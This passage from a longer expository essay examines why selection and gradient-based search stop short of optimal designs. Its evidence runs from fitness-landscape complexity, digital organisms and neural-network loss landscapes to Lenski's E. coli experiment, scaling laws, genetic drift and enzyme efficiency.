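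The rare natural exceptions fit this explanation. *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand* (Seo, Tlusty and Jo, 2026) reports that most of them change the meaning of a codon that used to end proteins, which leaves the existing proteins largely intact. Organisms that scientists have engineered to use altered codes survive, but less successfully.

Seo and colleagues argue that the genetic code looks better on a broader objective. A code that only limited errors would use a single amino acid for everything, so they also scored how well the number of codons for each amino acid matches how much of it organisms use. The real code came close to the best possible trade-off between the two goals. On error tolerance alone, it beat all 1,159 codes that differ from it in the meaning of one codon, as long as one common type of misreading had a weight of at least 4.2. That weight is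 plausible, but it is enough only if the harm of an error is proportional to the chemical difference. If the harm grows with the square of the difference, as Freeland and Hurst assumed, the weight has to be about 214.

Seo and colleagues treat this as a reason to prefer the proportional measure. That seems partly circular, because a measure chosen for making the code locally optimal cannot provide independent evidence that the code is locally optimal. Their result does not contradict the earlier search, in which a single swap changed the meaning of several codons at once.

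### Mutation rates that evolved too low

Selection can also act on the search process itself. Adaptation needs mutations, but most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so long-term adaptation should be fastest at an intermediate mutation rate. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic et al., 2008) tested whether selection finds this rate in populations of 3,600 "digital organisms", computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete.

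In one experiment, populations evolved at 15 fixed mutation rates for about 15,000 generations. The best rate was about 4.6 mutations per organism per generation. When the rate itself could evolve, it ended far below this, even in populations that started above the best rate and passed through it on the way down. Typical final fitness in those populations was about seven billion times lower than in populations held at the best rate.

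Harmful mutations hurt an organism's offspring immediately, while helpful ones may take many generations to appear. When Clune and colleagues mixed organisms that had the best long-term mutation rate with otherwise identical ones that never mutated, the non-mutating organisms drove the others to extinction within 40 generations in all 50 trials.

Clune and colleagues suspected that fitness valleys made the wait for helpful mutations too long, so they built simpler landscapes with valleys they could control. The evolved mutation rates were near-optimal when there was no valley or a narrow one, but orders of magnitude too low when the valleys were wider. A lower mutation rate also makes a valley harder to cross, which lengthens the wait and favours even lower rates. Selection can therefore leave a population less able to escape from a local optimum. This happened even though the organisms were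 asexual and lived in large populations, conditions that should make it easier for selection to maintain a useful mutation rate.

### Local optima in neural networks

Gradient descent also moves only to nearby designs, so it could get stuck in the same way. For example, suppose a network has one parameter w and outputs w times its input if that product is positive and 0 otherwise. It should output 1 when the input is 1. If w starts at −1, the output is 0, and no small change to w affects it. The gradient is therefore zero and training stops, although w = 1 would fit perfectly.

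Now suppose the network adds up the outputs of 100 such units, whose starting parameters are equally likely to be positive or negative. Training gets stuck only if all 100 start negative, which has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The extra parameters don't remove the bad region, but they make training very unlikely to start there.

A point with zero gradient may also be a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The loss x² − y² has one at x = y = 0. Saddle points like this one slow training but rarely stop it. If y starts at one millionth instead of zero, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 increases y by 2% per step, so y reaches 1 after about 700 steps.

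At a true minimum, the loss cannot fall in any direction. If every direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, a zero-gradient point in a network with n parameters would be a minimum with probability 2⁻ⁿ. This argument is too optimistic because the directions are not independent. Where the loss is already low, most directions lead up. Similarly, the chance that a design is a peak in the fully rugged NK model is 1/(N + 1) rather than 2^−N, because a very good design tends to be better than all its neighbours. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) found this pattern in small networks, where zero-gradient points with higher loss had a larger share of directions that curved down. This suggests that high-loss minima are rare but does not prove that there are none.

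Bad local minima exist. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2018) trained small networks to imitate other networks of the same size. A perfect solution therefore existed, but training often got stuck in a worse local minimum. Making the trained network slightly larger than the one it imitated greatly reduced the problem.

For very wide networks, it is possible to prove that gradient descent reaches zero training loss. Let r be the list of the network's errors on its training examples, and let the loss L be half the sum of their squares. If the steps are very small, the errors change according to

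dr/dt = −Hr,

where the matrix H records how much a change that corrects the output for one example also shifts the output for another. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of H, which is the slowest rate at which any pattern of errors shrinks. If λ stays above zero, L falls at least as fast as e^(−2λt). This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition again, with λ in the place of μ. In a wide enough network, each parameter needs to move so little that H barely changes, so λ does stay positive.

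*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Zhai and colleagues, 2018) proves a result of this kind, but the proof requires a width that grows with the sixth power of the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, that means at least around 10¹⁸ units. Later proofs require much smaller widths. But the proofs that rely on a nearly constant H describe networks whose internal features hardly change during training, while much of the success of practical networks comes from learning new features.

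Low-loss solutions that look separate may also be connected. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov et al., 2018) examined pairs of networks trained from different starting points. The loss was high on the straight line between the two networks in a pair, but it could stay low along a path with a single bend. Part of the apparent separation comes from symmetry, since swapping two units along with their connections changes the parameters but not what the network computes. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) accounted for this and other symmetries, and found straight paths with little or no loss barrier between separately trained GPT-2-type language models.

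*Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, Van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) reports that training often ends in long channels where the loss keeps falling extremely slowly as some parameters grow without limit. To an engineer, such a channel looks just like a flat local minimum.

Bad local minima therefore seem to be a much smaller obstacle for large networks than fitness valleys can be for evolving populations. But this conclusion is only about training loss. A network can fit all its training examples and still do badly on new ones, and two networks with almost the same loss can behave differently. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) studied language models trained further on the same task. The models fell into groups separated by barriers of higher loss. Some groups relied on which words two sentences shared, while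 others relied more on sentence structure.

The guarantees for very wide networks also assume that the network can fit every example. Large language models usually train on far more words than they have parameters, and no network can predict every next word, so their lowest attainable loss is above zero. Nobody knows exactly what it is. Even the global minimum is only the lowest loss that one fixed architecture can reach. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions, training may also miss a better strategy because the system never tries the actions that would reveal it.

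## How long the search takes

A search can fail even on a landscape without inferior peaks, because the climb may take too long. A process that accepts only improvements never returns to a design it has left, so it eventually stops at a peak. But each additional two-way choice doubles the number of possible designs, and on some landscapes a climb can pass through all of them.

### Long climbs to a single peak

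Suppose a machine has three switches, and its eight settings have these scores:

| Setting | 000 | 001 | 011 | 010 | 110 | 111 | 101 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Neighbouring settings in the table differ by one switch. A search that starts at 000 can therefore gain one point at a time and visit every other setting before it reaches the peak at 100, even though the peak is only one flip from the start.

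The same pattern works for any number of switches. Flipping a switch raises the score if it leaves an odd number of 1s among that switch and those to its left. With n switches, the longest climb has 2ⁿ − 1 steps. For 100 switches, that is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

This landscape is a version of the Klee–Minty cube, which Victor Klee and George Minty devised to show that the simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems, can be extremely slow. It is also semismooth, meaning it has a single peak, even if we hold any of the features fixed. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024) explain in *When is local search both effective and efficient?* that a landscape is semismooth exactly when it has no reciprocal sign epistasis.

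In a semismooth landscape with n two-way features, some climb reaches the peak in at most n steps from any starting point. If we hold fixed every feature that already matches the peak, the remaining landscape has only one peak, so unless the search is already there, there must be another feature whose change raises the score. After that change, the feature matches the peak too, and the same argument applies to the features that are left.

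Whether a search finds the short climb depends on how it chooses among improvements. On the switches, a search that always takes the largest improvement reaches the peak in at most n steps. But researchers have built other semismooth landscapes on which this rule takes exponentially long, and have done the same for many other popular rules.

When helpful mutations are rare, each one spreads through the population before the next arises, so the population in effect takes random uphill steps rather than always the largest one. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) adapts a result about the simplex method to this process. On certain landscapes with a single peak and n genes, the expected number of steps grows roughly like e raised to a constant times the cube root of n, even though a climb of fewer than n steps exists from every design. If the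 constant were 1, the climb would take about 22,000 steps with a thousand genes and about 10⁴³ with a million.

### Landscapes where every climb is long

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². A method whose steps grow exponentially, such as 2ⁿ, soon becomes impractical as n increases. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

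In 1988, Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis defined a class of problems called PLS, for polynomial local search. A problem belongs to PLS if a computer can quickly produce a starting design, calculate the score of any design, and either find a better neighbour or confirm there is none. The task is to find any local optimum, however poor. The hardest problems in the class are PLS-complete, which means a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe no such method exists.

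Kaznatcheev proved that finding a peak in Kauffman's NK model is PLS-complete even if each gene interacts with only two others. The proof also shows that on some of the model's landscapes, every climb from certain starting designs is exponentially long, whether or not a fast method for PLS exists. If no such method exists, no evolutionary process can quickly reach a peak on all of the model's landscapes, even with sex, drift or several mutations at once.

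Slow climbs and inferior peaks are different problems. In the fully rugged NK model, where scores are random, a climb with 100 genes typically ends after about six steps because there are so many peaks. The slowest landscapes have enough structure to keep an improving step available for a very long time. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) concludes that evolution could therefore continue without end on a finite landscape. The paper proposes candidates for such landscapes, from single genes to organisms for which learning carries a fitness penalty, but leaves open how common they are in nature.

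To find out what makes a landscape hard, researchers write its score as a sum of terms that each depend on a few features, and draw a line between any two features that share a term. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019), in *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints*, proved that if each of the n features has two settings, each term involves at most two features, and the lines form no loops, then every climb has at most n(n + 1)/2 steps. For 100 features, the limit is 5,050. With even a few loops, climbs can exceed this limit. The three also constructed landscapes where no feature interacts with more than three others but an exponentially long climb exists. A search that always takes the largest improvement avoids the long climb on those landscapes.

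On other landscapes, a long climb is unavoidable. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, January 2026) describes a landscape made of a chain of blocks, with eight features in each, and proves that every climb from one particular starting design is exponentially long. Earlier landscapes had this property too, but the new one has a simpler pattern of interactions, as measured by its pathwidth. Suppose a window slides along the chain so that each group of interacting features is in view together at some point, and no feature returns after leaving. The pathwidth is the largest number of features the window must hold, minus one. It is three for the new landscape and at least four for the earlier ones the paper analyses.

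A computer program given the whole landscape could easily find its global optimum. It would move along the chain and record the best score so far for each combination of settings in the window, of which there are at most 16. The landscape is hard only for a process that must improve at every step. The landscape cannot be semismooth, because semismooth landscapes have a short climb from every start.

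### Landscapes that are quick to climb

A landscape is smooth if the best setting of each feature does not depend on the others. Every improving step then corrects one feature permanently, so no climb has more than n steps.

Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez study a much broader class, conditionally smooth landscapes, in which the features have an order. Once the earlier features are right, the best setting of the next one does not depend on the later ones. Random uphill search is fast on all such landscapes, taking at most about n² steps on average for n features. At any time, correcting the next feature in the order is one of at most n available improvements, so the search makes this correction within n steps on average. The feature then stays correct, because changing it back would lower the score.

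The switches are conditionally smooth. With 100 switches, random uphill steps reach the peak within about 10,000 steps on average, even though a climb of 10³⁰ steps is possible. Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse design, is also fast on conditionally smooth problems. But a search that always takes the largest improvement can be exponentially slow.

The proofs of exponential time show that hard landscapes exist, but worst cases can be very rare. The simplex method is the best-known example. Companies have relied on it for decades because it is nearly always fast in practice, despite the Klee–Minty cube. Kaznatcheev defends studying worst cases by arguing that biologists have no sound basis for the random landscapes they usually simulate. In 2013, the largest landscape biologists had measured completely had only six genes, so no climb on it could have more than 63 steps. Measurements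 on that scale cannot show whether climbs among thousands of genes are short.

### The time needed to find a new function

Selection can improve a protein only if some version of it already does something useful. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues asked in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014) how long a population would need to find a DNA sequence with a new function. In their basic model, a sequence of L letters works if it differs from an ideal sequence in at most a fraction c of them. All other sequences are equally fit, so the population drifts at random until it finds one that works.

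With four possible letters, a random sequence differs from the ideal in about three quarters of its positions. Drift tends to bring the population back to this distance. If half the letters are wrong, a random mutation has a one-in-two chance of spoiling a correct letter but a one-in-six chance of correcting a wrong one, because it must hit a wrong letter and then replace it with the right one of three alternatives. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the expected search time is exponential in L if c is below ¾ and polynomial if c is above ¾.

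For example, suppose that a sequence of 1,000 letters works even if half of them are wrong. Only about one sequence in 10⁶⁴ works. Bacteria have existed for about 3.5 billion years, but even dividing every 20 minutes, they would have gone through only about 10¹⁴ generations. Having many populations search at once would not help much either. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that a polynomial number of independent searches, all starting far from the target, has almost no chance of succeeding in polynomial time.

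A slope in fitness changes the calculation. Slides by Pavlogiannis (2014), *Time scales of evolutionary trajectories w.r.t sequence length*, give the condition for exponential time when each correct letter multiplies fitness by r in a population of N:

c(1 + rᴺ⁻¹/3) < 1

If r is 1, the condition is that c is below ¾, as before. With a 1% advantage per letter and a population of 1,000, c has to be below about 0.00014, which is less than one letter in a sequence of 1,000. Selection would therefore find the target in polynomial time, provided the slope reaches far enough. If the slope covers only sequences fairly close to the target, a population that starts from a random sequence will probably never reach it.

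Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that evolution avoids the problem through a "regeneration process", which repeatedly restarts the search near the target. Gene duplication, for example, could keep producing spare copies of a gene that is k mutations away from the new function. Most copies would drift away, but each has roughly a 1/Lᵏ chance of reaching the function directly, so Lᵏ⁺¹ copies will almost certainly include a success. For a gene of 1,000 letters that needs two mutations, that is about a billion copies.

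In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, the biologist Claus Wilke (2014) objects that the exponential time follows from assuming that the fitness landscape is flat around its peaks, and that the regeneration process assumes that the search starts near the target. Whether real landscapes are like this is an empirical question, and in experiments, bacteria and digital organisms have evolved complex new functions within thousands of generations. Wilke also cites an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

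The criticism is fair for biology, since the theorems do not establish how far apart useful sequences are. But they do show that long periods and large populations are not enough to explain a new function. The explanation also needs a slope, a nearby starting point or many sequences that work.

### Crediting evolution with good decision rules

A similar problem arises in explaining how people make good decisions. The classical theory is that they choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good its possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. But no known method can do this quickly in every complicated situation. Many psychologists therefore suppose that evolution has given people shortcuts. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) examines three such theories. The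 first says that the mind selects from a toolbox of simple rules suited to different circumstances. The second says that the mind is divided into many specialised modules. The third, resource-rationality, says that people make the best trade-off between the quality of a decision and the computation needed to reach it.

Rich and colleagues stated evolution's part in these theories as a precise problem. Given a list of situations, the actions available, and how good each action would be in each situation, the task is to find a mind of the required type whose actions are good enough on average and whose use of computing resources stays below a limit. They proved that this problem is NP-hard for all three types, so if the usual assumptions of computer science are right, no process can solve every case of it in polynomial time. It is hard to tell whether some selection from a list of three-person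 teams includes every person exactly once, and they showed that any fast way to find good toolboxes, modules or resource-rational minds would also be a fast way to solve this puzzle. The problem stays hard even when the standard for "good enough" is very low.

The classical theory's mind, which maximizes expected utility, is surprisingly easy for evolution to find, because one short program works everywhere. The program goes through all the combinations of actions and possible situations and picks the best action, but running it would take far too long. The three theories describe minds that make decisions more easily but are harder for evolution to find.

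Rich and colleagues argue that this result applies to evolution even though evolution is random and has no goal, because randomness does not let a search exceed the limits of fast computation. A more serious objection than randomness is that the proof concerns a method that works for every possible environment, whereas our ancestors had to cope only with the environments they lived in. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly" and mostly presents problems that are easier than the worst case. People may therefore have excellent decision rules, but someone who credits evolution with finding them still has to explain what made it possible to find them.

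### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

The longest direct test of how quickly selection runs out of improvements began in 1988, when Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a small amount of glucose. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations so they can later make descendants compete against their ancestors. Fitness is the growth rate of the evolved bacteria divided by that of their competitor.

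After 50,000 generations, Wiser and colleagues fitted two formulas to the average fitness w after t generations. One is a hyperbola:

w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

As t grows, the fraction approaches 0.7007, so fitness can never exceed 1.7007 times the ancestor's. The other formula is a power law:

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

This has no ceiling, but its growth slows down. Once t is large, doubling the number of generations raises fitness by about 7%.

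In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then tested whether these formulas could predict fitness over the next 10,000 generations. They ran more than 1,100 competitions between samples from nine populations and a strain from generation 40,000, leaving out three populations that no longer suited the standard test. They chose that strain because small differences are easier to measure between strains of similar fitness.

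| Generations | Gain predicted by the hyperbola | Gain predicted by the power law | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–50,000 | 0.79% | 2.13% | 2.41% |
| 50,000–60,000 | 0.54% | 1.74% | 2.70% |
| 40,000–60,000 | 1.33% | 3.91% | 5.11% |

All nine populations improved over both periods. The hyperbola clearly underestimated the gains. Even the power law underestimated them over the full 20,000 generations, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 3.5% of the time if the power law were right.

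After 60,000 generations, which for humans would be about 1.5 million years, these bacteria had still not reached even a local optimum, despite a constant environment and enormous populations. According to the hyperbola, only about 4% further improvement was possible after generation 40,000, but the populations gained more than that in the next 20,000 generations.

The power law's fit to the data does not show that fitness can rise forever. Lenski and colleagues note that the growth rates it predicts stay within the range of known bacteria even millions of generations ahead, so the experiment could not detect a physical limit for a very long time. They also compared only two formulas. A curve with a higher ceiling, approached more slowly, might fit as well as the power law.

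The apparent lack of a ceiling could also depend on how researchers measure fitness. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) compares two measures. Fitness per generation is the logarithm of the evolved strain's growth divided by the logarithm of the ancestor's, minus one, so it differs from Lenski's measure only by a constant. Fitness per cycle is the first logarithm minus the second, and shows how much the evolved strain gains on the ancestor in a day.

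Suppose that in one competition the evolved strain multiplies 200-fold and the ancestor 20-fold. In another, the evolved strain uses glucose more wastefully, so the two strains multiply only 100-fold and 10-fold. The evolved strain gains tenfold on the ancestor both times, so its fitness per cycle is the same, but its fitness per generation rises from 0.77 to 1. The bacteria in Lenski's experiment did become more wasteful. Fink and Manhart constructed a hypothetical case in which fitness per cycle levels off while fitness per generation keeps rising.

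In a reanalysis of data from the first 50,000 generations, the power law fitted better than the hyperbola on both measures, so the missing ceiling does not seem to result from Lenski's choice of measure. But the margin was narrow. For fitness per generation, the power law accounted for 70.1% of the variation and the hyperbola for 68.2%. The prediction test is stronger evidence against the hyperbola, though it used only fitness per generation. The choice of measure mattered more for comparing populations, because the two measures ranked them differently at almost every point in the experiment.

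### Ceilings in training curves

Machine learning researchers also fit curves to estimate how much improvement remains. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a language model's loss at predicting text during pretraining falls as a power of the computation used. With the paper's exponent of about 0.05, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11%. The formula implies that the loss would approach zero with enough computation, which is impossible because text is not perfectly predictable.

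Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore added a floor:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, or 0.25 above the floor. Using ten times as many parameters and tokens would halve this excess, but would take about a hundred times the computation. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the formula to data reconstructed from the original paper and put the floor at 1.82. Under the refitted formula, the same model is only about 0.16 above the floor. A model's apparent distance from the optimum therefore depends heavily on the estimate of the floor, which nobody has observed directly. The curves also compare different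 networks, so they do not show that training one network further would continue the trend.

Reinforcement learning often shows a plateau. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study it. They describe the success rate R after an amount of computation C by

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ),

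where R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, this is the same kind of hyperbola that underestimated Lenski's bacteria. Here the curve predicted well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the early part of a run and extrapolated successfully to 100,000 hours.

The ceiling depended on the training method, however. Many changes to the method mainly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling, but some moved it. Doing the calculations in the network's last layer with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In *BroRL*, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a model that had stopped improving after about 3,000 training steps and let it make hundreds of attempts at each problem, and it began to improve again. A plateau in reinforcement learning may therefore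 show only that one way of searching has stopped finding improvements.

The same can happen when people do the searching. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies, takes about n² operations to calculate directly for n data points. In 1965, James Cooley and John Tukey published a method that needs only about n log n. Over the next six decades, researchers reduced the number of operations by constant factors but did not find a method with a slower rate of growth. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs very slightly fewer than n log n steps, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse*. In November, OpenAI proved that the optimum in the standard model of such calculations is about n√(log n), according to Andreas Maier (2026) in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*. For a million data points, log₂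 n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the older methods took roughly 4.5 times as many steps as necessary, ignoring constant factors, and the gap grows with n. Sixty years without a better growth rate was weaker evidence that none existed than it had seemed, because the people searching had probably tried many of the same ideas, so each new failure added less evidence than the one before.

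## Drift and noise: improvements too small to be selected

More time does not help when an improvement is so small that genetic drift outweighs it. Drift comes partly from accidents such as fires and storms. In sexual species it also comes partly from inheritance, since a parent may happen to pass on its other copy of a gene.

### The chance that a better variant spreads

Consider a species whose members carry two copies of each gene. A population of N individuals has 2N copies, and a new variant starts as one of them. Each copy of the variant raises its carrier's fitness by s. In the end the variant either disappears or replaces all the other copies, which geneticists call fixation. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived the probability of fixation:

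(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

A new neutral variant, which makes no difference to fitness, has a 1/(2N) chance of taking over a population of N diploid individuals, because all 2N gene copies are equally likely to do so. In a very large population, a new helpful variant has a chance of about 2s, where s is its fitness advantage, so even a variant with a 1% advantage disappears about 98% of the time.

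Now suppose that s is 10⁻⁵, or one extra offspring per 100,000. In a population of 10,000, the formula gives the better variant a fixation probability of 6.07 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁵ for a neutral variant, so the better variant fixes only about 1.2 times as often. In a population of 100 million, the probabilities are 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the better variant fixes about 4,000 times as often.

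For a real population, N has to be the effective population size, the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift. It can be far below the number of individuals alive. When a population grows and shrinks, its effective size is the harmonic mean of its sizes over time, so the smallest sizes affect it most. The effective size for humans is only about 10,000, largely because our ancestors were few for most of their history.

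Even in a very large population, chance can stop a beneficial variant from taking over, because its advantage may vary from one generation to the next, for instance with the weather. Kimura gives an example where the variant's average advantage is a tenth of the variance in that advantage. If the variant makes up 1% of the gene copies in a very large population, it has only about a 3% chance of taking over.

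### Why waiting does not help

Suppose a site in the genome has a better and a worse state, which differ by the same s of 10⁻⁵, and mutation turns each state into the other at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per copy per generation. A population of 10,000 in the worse state produces a better mutant about every 5,000 generations. Each better mutant has a fixation probability of 6.07 × 10⁻⁵, so one takes over after about 82 million generations on average. Worse mutants can also take over, with a fixation probability of 4.07 × 10⁻⁵, so the population then loses the better state after about 123 million generations on average.

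The site therefore spends about 60% of its time in the better state. If the genome has many such sites, about 60% of them are in the better state at any moment, and another billion generations would not change that. The general formula for this share, which appears in *A population genetic model for the evolution of synonymous codon usage*, is

1 / (1 + r e^(−4Ns)),

where r is the rate of mutation towards the worse state divided by the rate towards the better one. With equal rates and an s of 10⁻⁵, the formulas give:

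| Effective population size | Fixation of the better variant, relative to a neutral one | Share of sites in the better state |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.02 times | 51% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 times | 60% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 times | 98% |
| 1 million | 40 times | almost 100% |
| 100 million | 4,000 times | almost 100% |

If harmful mutations were three times as common as helpful ones, only a third of the sites would be in the better state in a population of 10,000. Each site in the worse state lowers fitness only slightly, but with 10,000 sites and equal rates of harmful and helpful mutations, about 4,000 are in the worse state, and together they lower fitness by about 8%.

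The same reasoning applies to traits that depend on many genes, such as the size of a cell. Lynch (2018), in *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*, modelled such traits in organisms with one copy of each gene, under constant selection. In the long run, the probability of finding a population at a given average trait value is proportional to

(mean fitness at that value)^(2N) × (the probability of that value without selection).

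If fitness follows a bell curve around a trait's best value and mutation has little influence, drift lowers the logarithm of mean fitness by an average of 1/(4N) per independent trait, where N is the effective population size. This loss doesn't depend on the strength of selection, because stronger selection keeps the trait's average closer to the best value but also makes a deviation of a given size lower fitness more. For an effective population size of 10,000, the loss is 0.0025% for one trait and about 2.5% for a thousand.

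### The drift barrier and mutation rates

According to Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis, selection improves a trait until the next improvement would be too small to overcome drift. Species with larger effective populations should therefore get closer to perfection. Lynch's main example is the mutation rate. As with the digital organisms, selection generally favours lower rates, even when a higher rate would speed up long-term adaptation. In 1937 Alfred Sturtevant asked why selection had not reduced the rate to zero.

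A gene variant that weakens DNA repair causes extra mutations throughout the genome. In a sexual species, its descendants soon inherit the variant without most of those mutations, so the variant's disadvantage is roughly the harm from one generation's extra mutations. According to *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate* (Zhu, Beichman and Harris, 2024), selection should remove the variant if this harm exceeds 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size. Suppose a harmful mutation lowers fitness by 0.1% on average. If N is 10,000, selection removes only variants that cause at least one extra harmful mutation per 20 offspring. If N is 100 million, one per 200,000 offspring is enough.

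Comparisons between species support the hypothesis. De Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026) report in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* that mutation rates per generation are 100 to 1,000 times lower in single-celled organisms with huge effective populations than in vertebrates. Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016) found the same tendency for short insertions and deletions of DNA across 14 species in *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*. But species with large populations also tend to have small bodies and short lives, so these comparisons cannot show that population size is the cause.

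In *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, Wei, Ho, Lynch and colleagues (2022) varied population size directly in *E. coli* over 1,000 days. Each day they transferred a tenth, a ten-thousandth or a ten-millionth (about a thousand cells) of each population to fresh broth. As the drift-barrier hypothesis predicts, the rate of single-letter mutations in normal bacteria rose 1.5-fold in the smallest populations and 1.3-fold in the middle ones, with no significant change in the largest.

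The other results fit less well. Wei and colleagues also started populations from bacteria without a working repair system, whose mutation rate was about 70 times normal. The rate then fell by 42% in the smallest populations but only 17% in the middle ones, although selection should be weaker in the smallest. Part of the reason may be that the smallest populations went through about 23 generations a day and the middle ones about 13. This difference in generations also makes the results for normal bacteria harder to interpret.

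When normal bacteria got fresh broth only every ten days, their mutation rate rose 121-fold on average. Wei and colleagues attribute this to hitchhiking, in which a variant that breaks DNA repair sometimes causes a very helpful mutation and, because the bacteria are asexual, spreads with it. They accept that drift cannot fully explain the result. Bacteria that got fresh broth only every 100 days probably had even smaller effective populations, but their mutation rate rose little if at all.

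### Yeast and vertebrates

Liu and Zhang (2021), in *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, argue that yeast's mutation rate is far above the drift barrier. If selection had pushed the rate down as far as drift allows, random mutations should nearly always raise it. To test this, they let mutations build up in yeast for about 1,500 generations, restarting every line from a single cell every two days so that selection had little effect. Of the 44 lines whose rates they could compare with the ancestor's, 19 had significantly higher rates and 13 had significantly lower ones. The rate had fallen by at least half in 10 of those 13.

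Liu and Zhang also found that deleting a single gene, PSP2, lowered yeast's mutation rate by 42%. They estimate that the actual mutation rate is more than 3,000 times the drift barrier for yeast and about 20 times the barrier for humans.

Wei and colleagues reply that the yeast built up its mutations while it lacked a repair gene, which changed the mix of mutations. They add that the hypothesis allows a species' mutation rate to fluctuate around the barrier. This could explain modest reductions, but it is less convincing for a single deletion that nearly halves the rate. Yeast without PSP2 grows more slowly in a medium similar to the one in the test, so lowering the mutation rate may reduce fitness. If so, selection may be holding the rate at a compromise, and a larger population would not necessarily lower it.

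The evidence from vertebrates is also mixed. Beichman, Zhu and Harris (2024) report in *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* that a study of 68 vertebrate species by Bergeron and colleagues found lower mutation rates per generation in species with larger effective populations. Humans, for example, have two to four times as many mutations per generation as mice. But de Manuel and colleagues doubt that the drift barrier explains the differences among mammals, or even among vertebrates, because effective population size varies much less within these groups than across all life. Mutation rates per generation vary by about one order of magnitude across animals, while generation times vary by three.

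Zhu and colleagues point out that some repair defects cause a fixed number of extra mutations per year of adult life. These defects do more harm in species that reproduce late, so selection against them depends on effective population size multiplied by generation time. Mice have about ten times the effective population size of humans, but human generations are longer by an even larger factor. Selection should therefore give humans better DNA repair in sperm and eggs, and mutations in these cells do build up about five times more slowly per year in humans than in mice. Across eight mammal species, the yearly rate also fell as generation time rose. These results support a modified version of the hypothesis, though eight species are few. Comparing population sizes alone can therefore predict the wrong ranking.

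### Enzymes far below the physical limit

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. When the molecules an enzyme works on are scarce, it can convert them no faster than it meets them. Lynch's book chapter *Enzymes and Metabolic Pathways* (2022) puts the highest achievable rate constant for this conversion in cells at 10⁸ to 10⁹ per second at a concentration of one mole per litre. *The moderately efficient enzyme* (Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues, 2011) collected measurements of several thousand enzymes and found a typical value of about 10⁵. For a typical enzyme, therefore, only about one meeting in 1,000 to 10,000 leads to a reaction.

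When the molecules an enzyme acts on are plentiful, the median enzyme converts about 10 of them per second, whereas the theoretical limit is 10⁶ to 10⁷ per second, according to BioNumbers' *Median kcat/KM number for the entire data set of enzymes*. A few enzymes do come close to the limit set by how often molecules meet. The best known is triosephosphate isomerase, which helps break down sugar.

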